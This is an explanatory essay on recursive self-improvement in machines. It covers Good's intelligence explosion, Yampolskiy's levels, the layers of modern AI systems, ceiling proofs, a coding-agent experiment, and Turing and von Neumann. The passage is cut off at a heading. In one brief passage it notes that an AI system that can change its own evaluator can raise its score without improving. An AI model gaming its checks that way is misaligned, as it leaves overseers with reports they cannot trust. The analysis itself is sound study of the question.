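# Fixed and changeable machine designs and the limits of recursive self-improvement

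## What it means for a machine's design to be fixed

In recursive self-improvement, each improvement to a system makes it better at producing the next one, either in itself or in a successor (a new system that it designs or helps to build). Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed this possibility since the 1950s, usually to understand how far machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence, and how fast. The answer depends largely on which parts of a machine can change.

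A machine's design is everything that determines how it works and learns, from the hardware up to the program, but not what it has learned or produced. The design is fixed if neither the machine nor anyone else changes it during the process under discussion. It is open if lasting changes to it are possible.

The basic claim is that a machine nobody can redesign can improve only as far as its design allows. For example, a chess program might score positions by adding up ten weighted features of the board and adjust the weights after every game. Its play will improve for a while and then level off, because some setting of the ten weights is the best available. If good play requires an eleventh feature, the program can't gain it by playing more games, though a programmer could add it in an afternoon.

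Put this way, the claim is nearly a truism. People usually infer from it that a machine with a changeable design could keep improving without any such ceiling. Both that inference and what counts as the "design" of something as layered as a modern AI system are disputed.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it could presumably design something better than itself, unless people had stumbled on the best possible design. The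 new machine would in turn be a better designer, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. David Chalmers later turned this into a formal argument about generations of machines.

Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some quotations of the passage leave out this condition, but the fuller extract in *Technological Singularity* includes it. Good thought that someone would more likely than not build such a machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

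Good's argument from "could design better machines" to "explosion" needs an unstated premise, that a better design can be put into effect once it is found. Somebody or something must be able to build it, have the materials and the money, and be allowed to go ahead. Suppose that the ultraintelligent machine sits in a locked room with its program in read-only memory, and that its output goes into a filing cabinet. It could draw up a better machine every week without any increase in machine intelligence. The drawings would also stop improving at some point, since the same machine would make all of them with the same skill. The second generation has to be built before it can design a third. The argument also assumes that better designs exist and that the machine can find them, and people dispute those premises too.

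### Learning, changing oneself and building a successor

In the introduction to his 1965 paper, Good says that later machines will "all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines", on principles he does not try to guess. He describes a series of machines, each designing the next, but retellings often change this. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that Good proposed machines would become smart enough to "make themselves smarter", which suggests a single machine modifying itself. The difference matters here because a machine that cannot modify itself can still design a successor.

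When the chess program adjusts its ten weights, it learns within its design, because it changes how it plays but keeps the same rules for learning. If it added an eleventh feature to its own code or replaced its method of adjusting weights, it would be changing its design. If it wrote a second program with eleven features for somebody else to run, it would have designed a successor without changing its own design.

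AI companies now work in roughly this last way. A language model in service normally has frozen weights, meaning that the numbers set in training stay the same whatever it does in a conversation. The same model can write code for training the next one. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. This definition does not require the system to modify itself. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point, since people still chose most of the research goals.

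Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, bases an account of AI progress on this separation. Drexler argues that advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do, so improvements in AI will speed up further improvements. The recursion occurs in the development process as a whole, and no component of that process has to rewrite itself. In Drexler's phrase, "stable systems build stable systems". For example, a translation service can get better every year because a development team, human or automated, trains and ships new versions, even though the translator in use never learns anything.

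Drexler also argued that agents which transform themselves would be harder to build than this and would add little value, so there would be little incentive to make them. His claim about difficulty has held up well, but his claim about value now looks weaker. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that language models now routinely rewrite the control code around them. Editing control code is still far from the open-ended self-transformation Drexler had in mind, so his prediction has not clearly failed.

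A successor is arguably just a changed version of the original system. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) asked what "self" refers to if a program ends up replacing most of its own source code. Yampolskiy suggested speaking instead of recursive source-code improvement, in which a system tries to create a different system that is better at the same goals. For small programs, self-modification and building a successor do seem equivalent, since a program that overwrites its own file and restarts has done much the same as one that writes a new file. But a self-editing program needs write access to its own code, while a successor that requires a new training run needs chips, data, money and usually somebody's approval.

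### The layers of a present AI system

The design of a modern AI system has several layers, each of which may be fixed or open to change. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI agent into a trained model and the software around it, both operating in an environment, and treats the mechanism that improves these as a further component. If the machinery underneath the model and the test that judges changes are counted separately, there are seven layers.

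Hardware is the slowest part to change. Chip companies take years to design a new generation and have it made, and AI developers mostly choose among the chips on sale, though they can now switch between them much faster. Willison (2026) transcribed a video for prospective investors in which Anthropic says that moving its models to a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers months, and that in 2026 a Claude model did it for AMD's chips in three days with almost no human intervention. The move required new software but did not change the chips themselves.

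A neural network's architecture is the kinds of components it has and how signals pass between them. Researchers choose it before training, and changing it substantially generally means training a new model. All current frontier models use the Transformer architecture, and Anthropic notes that ideas of that importance arrive years apart. Programs that search for better architectures have existed for about a decade, but when Drexler reviewed them in 2019, people still had to define the range of architectures to search.

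A model's weights are hard to classify. During training, they are what the system is learning. Once the developer freezes them and releases the model, they determine how it works, so it makes sense to count them as part of its design. The developer can still change them by further training, which takes from hours for a small adjustment to months for a full run. People who use the model over the internet cannot change them, but anyone with the files of an openly released model can, given the hardware. Some systems adjust their weights during use, a technique called test-time training, and Chen and colleagues describe those updates as lasting for a session.

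The training procedure consists of the data, the goal the model is trained toward, and the algorithm that turns errors into changes in the weights. The developer's researchers can edit the code in minutes, but the edit doesn't change existing models. It matters only in the next training run, when it can have a large effect. Anthropic calls such improvements "compute multipliers". With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of computing train a model that would otherwise have needed 100, and successive multipliers compound.

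The scaffold, which many papers call the harness, consists of the prompts, tools, tests and control code that turn a trained model into a working agent. Nearly all of it is text, so the developer, a user with the right access, or the agent itself can change it in minutes. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, changes to the scaffold accumulate indefinitely, whereas a revised answer lasts only as long as the task that prompted it. These properties make the scaffold the most convenient place for experiments in which an agent rewrites part of itself.

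The improver is the part of a system that proposes changes to the system. Liu and colleagues use the word more broadly, so that it also covers judging, selecting and applying the changes, and they write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here Xₖ is whatever is being revised in round k, Φₖ is the feedback on how well it did, and Iₖ is the improver. If I stays the same from round to round, the agents may keep getting better while the method of improving them does not. Liu and colleagues warn that a series of better agents does not by itself show that the ability to make further improvements has grown. The process is recursive only if X can include I. In a self-editing agent, the improver may be a few files that the agent can rewrite in minutes, while in an AI company it is the research staff and their models and tools, which change over months.

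The last layer is the evaluator, the test or judge that decides which changes to keep. It may be a set of software tests, a proof checker, another model or a person. It is often technically easy to change, but people keep it fixed on purpose, because a system that can change its own test can raise its score without getting better at anything. Chen and colleagues' main distinction is between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement. They classified nearly all of the papers they surveyed as bounded. The count is rough, because a single annotator sorted the papers largely with keyword rules, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much.

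A claim that a design is "fixed" therefore has to specify which layer is fixed, and often for whom and over what period. Someone running an assistant on a laptop this afternoon may be able to change its scaffold but not its weights. The company that trains it can change both over the coming year, but probably not the architecture.

### Yampolskiy's three levels

Yampolskiy sorted self-changing software by whether a change improves it and whether that improvement makes the next one easier. Knowing which layer changed is not enough to determine either.

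In this scheme, self-modification means change without improvement. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their own code each time they copy themselves so that detection software will not recognise them, but the program's behaviour stays the same.

Self-improvement raises performance without changing the underlying method. A genetic algorithm, for instance, can tune a program's parameters by generating many candidate settings, keeping those that score best on a given measure, and recombining them. The easy gains come early, and later ones are smaller. A compiler translates programs into a form that a computer can run, and can speed them up in the process. Running a compiler on its own source code therefore looks like recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy supposes that the first pass makes the compiler perhaps 20 per cent more efficient, the second adds 3 per cent, and after a few more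 passes the gain is zero. These numbers are only illustrative, but we should expect the gains to stop, because the faster compiler contains the same optimisations as the slower one and only applies them sooner.

In recursive self-improvement, a system repeatedly replaces its method with a fundamentally different one, and each version is better than the last at producing the next. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015, so the following one is hypothetical. A program that improves itself by random trial and error might find a way to predict which trials are worth making, adopt that in place of the old method, and use it to find a still better one. Engineering a faster kind of memory would also qualify, but buying more memory would not.

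A weakness of Yampolskiy's definition is that it mixes a mechanism with a result. A recursively self-improving system "gets better at getting better", and Yampolskiy adds that it should, in theory, escape diminishing returns. But a system might improve its own improver in every round and still have diminishing returns, gaining less each time and approaching a limit. Yampolskiy leaves open whether some upper bound stops the process after finitely many useful rewrites. It is safer to define recursive self-improvement by the mechanism and treat unlimited growth as a separate question.

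Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, applied the three levels to current language models and agents. They placed virtually all of them at the middle level, including agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, and judged that no deployed system had convincingly reached the third. Their review covers individual models and agents. A laboratory whose models help to build the next models is another kind of candidate. It fits Yampolskiy's category of indirect recursive improvement, in which people and AI systems share the work. In direct improvement, the system makes every modification itself. Yampolskiy hesitated to call the human-led version self-improvement, arguing that the scientists involved were not getting any smarter.

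Even a system at the third level might keep some parts unchanged. Yampolskiy asked whether it would have to, and named its encoded goals and the module that verifies new versions as the most likely parts. He compared them to stretches of DNA that stay the same across related species.

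## Why improvement within a fixed design levels off

The limit on the chess program with ten adjustable weights is one case of a general result, which has a short proof and applies to anything whose quality has a maximum.

Let V₀ be the system's quality at the start and Vₙ its quality after n rounds of improvement. Suppose that nothing the system can turn into has a quality above B. The gain in each round is the new quality minus the old one, so when we add up the gains, all the intermediate values cancel:

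g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ = Vₙ − V₀ ≤ B − V₀

The total gain over any number of rounds can't exceed the distance from the start to the maximum. If no round makes the system worse, the gains must also shrink towards zero, because infinitely many gains above any fixed positive size would add up to more than that distance.

Suppose a program passes 40 per cent of a set of tests, which leaves 60 percentage points to gain. At most six rounds of improvement can each gain ten points or more, at most 60 can each gain one point or more, and at most 600 can each gain a tenth of a point or more.

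The proof doesn't show how quickly the program will improve. The program could gain nothing for a hundred rounds and then thirty points in one. It also may never reach the maximum. If it starts at 40 per cent and gains 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, it will approach 60 per cent but never pass it, although 100 per cent was possible. So a system may level off far below its maximum because its way of searching no longer finds large enough improvements.

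### Shrinking gains do not prove a ceiling

Gains can shrink without a ceiling, but a ceiling forces them to shrink. For example, if a system gains 1/2 a unit in the first round, then 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, its total gain after n rounds is 1 − 1/2ⁿ units, which never reaches 1.

The second system gains 1/2, then 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. These gains also shrink towards zero, but their total eventually passes any limit, because they can be split into endlessly many groups that each add up to at least 1/2. The first group is just 1/2. The next two gains, 1/3 and 1/4, add up to more than 1/2, because each is at least 1/4. The next four, from 1/5 to 1/8, are each at least 1/8, so they also add up to more than 1/2. The next eight also add up to more than 1/2, and the pattern continues forever. Each group is twice as long as the one before, so progress becomes extremely slow. The total passes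 2 after ten rounds, but it takes about 33,600 rounds to pass 10. Somebody watching the later rounds would probably conclude, wrongly, that the second system had hit a ceiling.

Whether improvement appears to level off also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose successive versions of a program fail on one step in 10, one in 100 and one in 1,000. The success rate per step rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 per cent, so the gains shrink as it approaches 100 per cent. But the average number of steps per failure grows tenfold each time and has no maximum. A user would care mostly about whether the program finishes a whole job. If failures are independent, the gain of 0.9 percentage points between the second and third versions raises the chance of finishing a 500-step job from less than 1 per cent to about 61 per cent.

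### A compiler that compiles itself

The self-compiling compiler that Yampolskiy discusses stops improving almost at once. In *Recursion, Magic*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) points out that in the simplest version, a second round of self-compilation brings no further gain, because the faster copy turns the same source code into identical output.

Yudkowsky also considers a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has tried all its optimisations. A second pass does help in this case, because a faster copy can try more of them in the time allowed. If the first pass makes the compiler 20 per cent faster, and optimisation increases in proportion to speed, the next two versions are 24 and 24.8 per cent faster than the original, and later versions approach a limit of 25 per cent.

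The gains in this example are 20 points, then 4, then 0.8, each a fifth of the previous one. In general, if every gain produces a further gain k times as large, and k is less than 1, the total is the first gain divided by 1 − k. Here that is 20 divided by 0.8, or 25 points. With k at 0.9 the total would be 200 points, and with k at 1 or above there is no finite total. Yudkowsky rightly calls the assumption of proportionality unrealistic, but the example shows that the total gain can be limited even when each improvement leads to another.

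In a follow-up post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky compares the one-time gain from an ordinary compiler compiling itself to buying a single bond. In a comment under the post, he adds that a process that feeds its output back into itself can stall almost indefinitely if that output is "flat or bounded".

The compiler has no operation for inventing optimisations, so a new one would have to come from a programmer, as would the chess program's eleventh feature.

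### Fixed and growing reachable sets

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, generalise this point to AI agents that revise code. Their central idea is the reachable set, which is all the versions or outputs a system can get to through the changes open to it. The ceiling is the highest quality in that set. The compiler's reachable set is little more than the original program and a faster copy.

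Their main result, which they call the stationarity dichotomy, covers two cases. If everything the system can reach has a quality of at most B, the gains add up to no more than B − V₀ and must shrink to zero, as proved above. If instead the reachable set keeps growing fast enough for every round to gain at least some fixed positive amount c, then quality after n rounds is at least V₀ + nc, which eventually passes any limit. For example, if c is 0.01, quality rises by at least one unit every hundred rounds.

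Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues summarise their result as showing that self-revision levels off whenever the reachable set stays fixed, and can avoid this only if the set keeps growing. This also requires assuming that quality has a maximum within the set. For example, a program that searches for ever larger prime numbers, scored by the largest it has found, only outputs members of one fixed set, the primes. But there is no largest prime, so with enough time and memory its score has no ceiling. The researchers acknowledge the gap, and describe bounded quality as the assumption their result depends on. For measures without a maximum, they still expect progress to level off, partly because the remaining errors get harder to fix, but they don't claim to have proved it.

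The two halves also need different measures. If quality is the share of tests passed, it can't exceed 1, so it can't keep rising by a constant amount forever, however much the reachable set grows. The second half therefore applies only to a measure without a maximum.

They also go too far in saying that escape requires gains that stay above a fixed floor, and that a system whose gains shrink will level off even if its reachable set keeps growing. Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on are a counterexample, because they eventually fall below any fixed floor, yet their total grows without limit. The second half of the dichotomy proves that a constant gain is sufficient for unlimited growth, but not that it is necessary. The claim would be true by definition if "escape" meant escape from diminishing returns, but it would not then establish whether there is a ceiling.

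### The ceiling of a frozen model

If a developer freezes an agent's trained model but lets the agent rewrite its scaffold, the software around the model, is the reachable set fixed?

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues think not, and give the example of an agent stuck on a test that passes and fails at random. The agent can't tell whether its repairs work, so it writes a small script that runs the test in isolation, which it can reuse in every later round. It can now make some repairs that it couldn't have checked before, though the model's weights haven't changed.

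They still expect the frozen model to limit improvement eventually. Let W be the model's weights and V*(W) the best quality the model can achieve with any scaffold it can construct. Once the agent has found the most useful scaffolds, further rewriting can't take it past V*(W). Improving beyond that requires changing the weights or the architecture.

In a hypothetical example, an agent's first scaffold might allow a quality of up to 0.60, a scaffold with a better debugging tool 0.75, and the best scaffold it could ever write 0.85. Its score might level off near 0.60 for a long time, jump when the agent wrote the tool, and level off again. A frozen model therefore guarantees an eventual limit but not a smooth approach to it, so they want audits to cover the scaffold as well as the model.

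This conclusion depends on two assumptions that are stated openly but not proved. One is that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the reachable set while the weights stay the same. The other is that V*(W) exists and holds for every scaffold the model can build. A proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, verifies the algebra, but no proof checker can establish that real agents satisfy these assumptions, and nobody has measured either one.

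The first assumption seems likely to hold in at least some cases, since an agent that can run tests can do things that an agent without tests can't. But it is hard to make precise, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues admit they have no principled way to tell an action that enlarges the set from ordinary work within it. For example, writing a test looks like ordinary reasoning about the code, while running it is more like acquiring a tool.

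The strength of the second assumption depends on how quality is measured. If quality is the share of tests passed, the assumption holds trivially because the ceiling is at most 1, and the frozen model matters only if its own ceiling is below 1. If quality has no natural maximum, assuming that V*(W) exists is a substantial claim about what a fixed model can do with the programs it writes. The assumption also fails if the scaffold is allowed to change the weights. In SEAL, for example, a model writes its own training data and developers' code then updates the model with it, so W is no longer frozen. This approach has a different limit, because the model gets worse at earlier tasks as the updates accumulate.

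### Picking the best of several agents

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that running many agents and keeping the best answer can't raise the ceiling, as they define it, above that of the best agent. The team's reachable set combines the agents' sets, so its best item must already be in one of them. If three agents have ceilings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the team's ceiling is 0.8. A team may get there sooner, because in each round it can keep whichever agent's gain is largest. The researchers had first conjectured that a team could beat its best member, but their attempt to verify this in Lean turned up a counterexample.

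The result is correct but easy to misread. The ceiling is the highest quality an agent reaches on any single task, not its average over many tasks. Suppose one agent can solve only algebra problems and another only geometry problems. Each scores 1 on its best task, so the ceiling is 1 for each agent and for the pair. But on an exam that is half algebra and half geometry, each agent alone scores 50 per cent, while choosing the better of their answers to each question scores 100 per cent. Benchmarks normally report averages like these, so adding agents with different strengths can raise a benchmark score a good deal, provided there is a way to identify the better answer.

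A developer who cannot reliably recognise the right answer may fall back on a majority vote, which is right on every task only if fewer than half of the agents fail on each one. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested 30 agents on 55 programming tasks. A majority failed on 23 of the tasks, and on at least one task all 30 failed. The agents were five repeats of only six setups, which combined two Claude models with three kinds of feedback. Agents built on models from different companies might fail on different tasks, but this experiment could not test that.

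### What happens when coding agents revise their work

The main experiment on levelling off used the same 55 tasks, which came from SWE-bench Lite, a public collection of real software problems with tests for the repairs. An agent had four rounds to solve each problem. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran every task five times in each of six conditions, for a total of 1,650 runs. Each condition paired one of two models, the stronger Claude Sonnet or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, with one of three kinds of feedback: nothing about the previous attempt, the previous attempt itself, or the previous attempt plus a list of the target tests it still failed.

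The average improvement in each task's best score so far shrank with every round:

| Model | Gain in round 2 | Gain in round 3 | Gain in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

We would expect these gains if there were a ceiling, but they are weak evidence for one. The score is the fraction of tests passed, so the gains had to shrink eventually for any agent, and the experiment could only show how soon. Three gains per model are also too few to tell a bounded series from an unbounded one. Sonnet's gains fall by a little more than half each time, much like the series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, while Haiku's last two are nearly equal.

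The measurement method probably exaggerated the decline. Once a task passed, the agent stopped working on it, but the task still counted in the average with a gain of zero. The remaining tasks were also the harder ones. With the most detailed feedback, 113 of Sonnet's 275 runs still had room to improve after the first round, and only 49 did by the last. Some decline would appear even if the agent's ability to improve a given piece of code had not changed.

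The choice of tasks was unusual too. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues wrote their own scoring program, which initially rejected known-correct solutions to 23 of the 50 tasks they first selected. They fixed part of the problem, dropped tasks from two large software projects that the program couldn't handle, and replaced them. They think the resulting set is probably easier than SWE-bench Lite as a whole.

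Using a better model helped much more than anything else the experiment varied. Sonnet solved 85 to 89 per cent of tasks and Haiku 44 to 49 per cent, counting a task as solved when at least 60 per cent of its tests passed. The type of feedback made no detectable difference, though the experiment was too small to rule one out. The gap between the models fits the idea that each model has its own ceiling. But neither model got new tools or was allowed to build any, so these figures don't measure V*(W).

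They also studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company, work that nobody had selected to suit a benchmark. A session was a run of commits (saved sets of changes), each made less than four hours after the last. About half the sessions had only one commit. In 70 per cent of the rest, the amount of changed code fell as the session went on. In a fitted model, each commit typically changed 77 per cent as much code as the one before.

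The pattern was much the same in 9,395 sessions by human programmers at the same company in 2021 and 2022, before it had adopted AI tools. Each commit typically changed 86 per cent as much code as the last. The comparison is loose, because the two groups worked on different projects several years apart. Still, it undermines the inference that the reachable set must be fixed because activity falls. People tend to make the large changes first and then polish, and they stop when the work is finished. The amount of code changed is also a poor measure of quality, since a one-line correction can matter more than the thousand lines before it.

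A further check did not support the explanation. If a stronger model can reach better code, more of what it writes should survive to the end of a session, but the survival rates for Claude Opus and the weaker Claude Sonnet were both about 0.55. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the programmers chose which model to use and often gave the two different kinds of work.

A fixed reachable set is only one possible cause of the slowdown. The remaining tasks may be harder, or the work may be nearly done. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models AI research and development as a feedback loop, includes another cause, "frontier hardness", in which improvement becomes less productive as capability advances, even if the system is just as good at turning its capability into further research. That could slow progress even with no ceiling nearby.

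Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe, but did not run, an experiment that could separate some of these explanations. It would keep one model frozen and give it four scaffolds in turn: no tools, then the ability to run tests, then to search code as well, and finally to write new tools and keep them. Each version would attempt the same tasks for the same number of rounds, continuing even after a success. If richer scaffolds solved tasks that simpler ones never solved in any number of attempts, that would be evidence that the reachable set can grow around a frozen model. If all four levelled off at the same point, that would be evidence against their hypothesis. Experiments with editable improvers address a related question, but they usually change several things at once.

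### How high the ceiling might be

Even if every system has a ceiling, this may matter much less than it seems, because the proof requires only that B exist and doesn't show how large it is.

A system that starts with a quality of 1 and has a ceiling of 1,000,000 could improve tenfold in each of six rounds, with each gain ten times the one before, and then stop. This is consistent with the proof. For those six rounds, the process would look exactly like an intelligence explosion, and if the quality were skill at designing machines, it would be one. Good's argument requires a ceiling well above human ability and a way of reaching it, but not endless improvement.

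Some tasks have a low limit on performance, which we have already reached. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers, which researchers have solved completely, so a greater intelligence could not play it better. Other problems have no general solution at any level of intelligence. But for intelligence as a whole, Yampolskiy treats only the physical upper limit as indisputable, since computers need matter and energy. He says that we are "obviously far away" from any limit set by the amount of matter in the universe.

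The ceiling for a particular frozen model is presumably much lower than that. It could be slightly or far above what the model achieves with its present scaffold, and we can't tell which just because improvement levels off under that one scaffold.

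## How a fixed machine can still run new programs and learn

The chess program with ten weights levels off because its programmer fixed the list of features. The processor it runs on is even more rigid, since its wiring doesn't change between games, but it could also run a chess program with eleven features, or one that invents its own. One layer of a machine can therefore be completely fixed without usefully limiting the layer above it, which is the main objection to the claim that a machine can improve only as far as its fixed design allows.

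### Turing's universal machine

The first large electronic computers did not separate the layers in this way. Operators of Colossus, a British codebreaking computer of 1944, and the American ENIAC of 1945 had to reroute cables by hand and set switches for each new task, according to Copeland and Proudfoot's *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*. In 1936, the British mathematician Alan Turing had already worked out how to avoid this, but only on paper.

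A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a scanner that moves along an endless tape, one square at a time, reading and printing symbols. A table of instructions lists what it does for each combination of its internal state and the symbol under the scanner. One of Turing's examples has four states and a table that only lets it print 0 and 1 alternately forever.

The universal machine also has a fixed table, but it uses that table to read another machine's table, encoded on its tape, and follow the instructions in it. It prints alternating digits when given the four-state table and multiplies when given a table for multiplication. One fixed machine can therefore simulate any Turing machine. Because a program can write on the tape that stores it, it can also alter itself or write a new program.

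A universal machine has a fixed layer, the built-in table, and an open one, the program on the tape. The proof that gains must shrink assumes a highest quality among everything a system can turn into. The built-in table creates no such maximum, because it excludes nothing that another computer could do. Turing wanted to show that no Turing machine can perform certain tasks, even with unlimited time and tape, but a different built-in table wouldn't help with those, since the limit applies to every Turing machine.

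### Speed, memory and finding the program

A digital computer with the right program can carry out any computing process, provided it has enough memory and speed is ignored (Turing, 1950, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*). When Turing asked whether a computer could pass for a person in a typed conversation, he allowed for hardware changes that added memory and increased speed, as well as for supplying a program.

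The computer then running at Manchester could store about 165,000 binary digits. Turing guessed that a machine would need about a billion, roughly 6,000 times as many, to pass for a person. If he was right, no program could have made the Manchester computer pass without additional storage.

Limited memory also brings back the ceiling, at least in principle. A store of 165,000 binary digits has 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements, a number about 50,000 digits long. Because that number is finite, some arrangement is the best by any given measure. But no search could check a noticeable fraction of them, so we can infer almost nothing from this ceiling about when a program on such a machine would stop improving.

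Speed affects how soon a machine reaches a result but not, in theory, which results it can reach. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007), an analysis of whether a program could improve itself without limit, illustrates this with an AI as capable as a person. If computers kept getting cheaper at their historical rate, ten years later the same software would run 1,000 times as fast for the same money. It could read a book with full comprehension in a second and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. It still couldn't learn anything that the original couldn't learn given enough time. The speed would matter in practice, however, since a problem that takes the original a thousand years would take the faster version one year.

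The most serious gap is that a universal machine can run a better program but may have no way to find one. If the program we want is only 100 binary digits long, about as much as a dozen letters of text, there are around 10³⁰ candidates. A computer that tested a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Useful programs are far longer, so any practical search needs some knowledge of where to look.

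Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He estimated that sixty programmers working at that rate could write the program for his conversation test in about fifty years if they made no mistakes. As a faster route, he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He pointed out that if the teacher could communicate only through rewards and punishments, the pupil could receive no more binary digits of information than the number of rewards and punishments given. At one a second, passing on a billion digits would take more than thirty years, so he wanted the teacher to be able to give instructions in a language too.

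Turing also expected the first child programs to be poor. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. This process would resemble evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. The plan so relied on people redesigning the program as well as on the program's own learning.

### How a learning machine's rules can change

A program that learns changes its own rules of behaviour. This seems contradictory because the machine's rules are supposed to determine how it will react whatever happens to it, so nothing that happens should be able to change them.

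Turing agreed that those rules never change. The rules that change during learning are "of a rather less pretentious kind", and hold only for a time. He suggested the United States Constitution as a parallel, presumably because Congress can pass and repeal laws while the Constitution stays the same. The comparison is imperfect because the Constitution includes a procedure for amending itself and a computer's basic circuits usually don't.

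The temporary rules can be important. Turing imagined a machine with a system of logic built in. At each point in an argument the system permits many steps, and the choices among them "make the difference between a brilliant and a footling reasoner". The machine could store rules for choosing, such as never using a method once another has proved quicker. A teacher might supply some of these rules, and the machine might work out others from experience. Each rule would affect how the machine tackled every later problem, including the problem of finding more such rules. In principle, then, a machine could improve its method of improvement by changing only its memory.

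Whether a change counts as learning or redesign therefore depends partly on how someone wrote the program. If the chess program keeps its ten features in a list it can add to, acquiring an eleventh is ordinary learning, but if the features are part of its unalterable code, the same step requires a redesign, even though the game and the processor are the same.

### A machine that builds machines

Turing's machines print symbols and can't build anything. The mathematician John von Neumann, who knew Turing's work, wanted to understand machines that build other machines. His December 1949 lectures on the subject were published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). They start from two observations that seem to conflict. The first is that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and a machine that builds another apparently needs a full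 description of it plus instructions for assembling it, so each generation should be simpler than the last. The second is that living things reproduce without getting simpler, and over time some of their descendants have become far more elaborate.

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts of a dozen or so kinds, such as girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and devices that join or cut. A chain of girders can carry a coded description of any machine X, written φ(X). The self-reproducing machine has three components:

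- The constructor, A, builds X from loose parts when it has φ(X), and uses up the description as it goes.
- The copier, B, turns any description into two copies of it.
- The controller, C, switches the other two on in the right order.

None of these can reproduce by itself. But suppose that somebody assembles all three and attaches the description φ(A + B + C). Reproduction then takes three steps:

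1. C starts B, which replaces the description with two copies.
2. C starts A, which follows one copy and builds a new A + B + C, destroying that copy in the process.
3. C attaches the remaining copy to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

The offspring is (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), exactly what the parent was at the start. The parent no longer has a description and can't reproduce again, but Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, notes that a copier making three copies would solve this.

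The machine has to contain a description of itself. This would be circular if the description also had to include a description of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoids this by having the constructor follow the chain as instructions and the copier duplicate the same chain without interpreting it. He also defines A and B so that they work for any machine, and only then applies them to themselves.

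### Which changes are inherited

A self-reproducing machine can also carry another device, D, which might do anything. The parent then consists of A + B + C + D and a description of all four. Von Neumann argues that the effect of a random change to one element depends on where the change is.

If a change to the description falls in the part that specifies D, the constructor builds a different device, D′, and the copier duplicates the altered text. The offspring therefore has both D′ and the instructions for making it, and passes them on. If D itself is damaged or improved while the description stays the same, the offspring will have the original D, because the constructor works from the description and not from the parent's body.

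A fault in the parent's own constructor, copier or controller usually stops it from reproducing properly. For example, the controller might fail to start the copier at the right time. If the fault is in the description of one of these components, the parent can still build an offspring, but von Neumann expects the offspring to be sterile. Some changes to these descriptions would presumably be harmless, and a few might help, but he thinks a random change is most likely to be fatal.

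In this scheme, A + B + C works rather like the universal machine's built-in table. It can stay the same for any number of generations while D becomes much more complicated than A + B + C, so a fixed constructor doesn't limit the complexity of what it builds.

The ability to build from any description doesn't supply the complexity of the machine being built. Von Neumann conceded that a description of X is, on any reasonable view, as complex as X. So if a later machine is more complex than an earlier one, something must have changed the description, and in his example that change is purely accidental. A machine that wrote better descriptions on purpose would need an additional ability. Von Neumann treated the question of whether machines could progress from simple to complicated types, and from less to more efficient ones, as separate from self-reproduction. He expected to establish that self-reproduction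 is possible, but he said that the question about progress first needed a clearer definition of "efficiency".

### Two thresholds

Von Neumann concluded that a machine needs some minimum number of parts to build others that are equally or more complex. With fewer parts, it can build only things simpler than itself. Above the minimum, the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, but had no good estimate. He had no exact definition of complexity, but used it to mean roughly the difficulty of what a thing can do.

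In his 1950 paper, Turing compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron entering a pile below the critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a larger pile the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought that an idea presented to most human minds produces on average less than one further idea, while in a few minds it can lead to a whole theory. The self-compiling compiler is below the threshold of one further gain per gain, since each of its gains leads to another only a fifth as large. Turing asked whether a machine could be above the threshold, but didn't claim to have an argument that one could.

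Passing one threshold doesn't guarantee passing the other. For example, a machine might be able to build anything it has a description of but never produce an idea that leads to another.

### Hall's search for a universal learner

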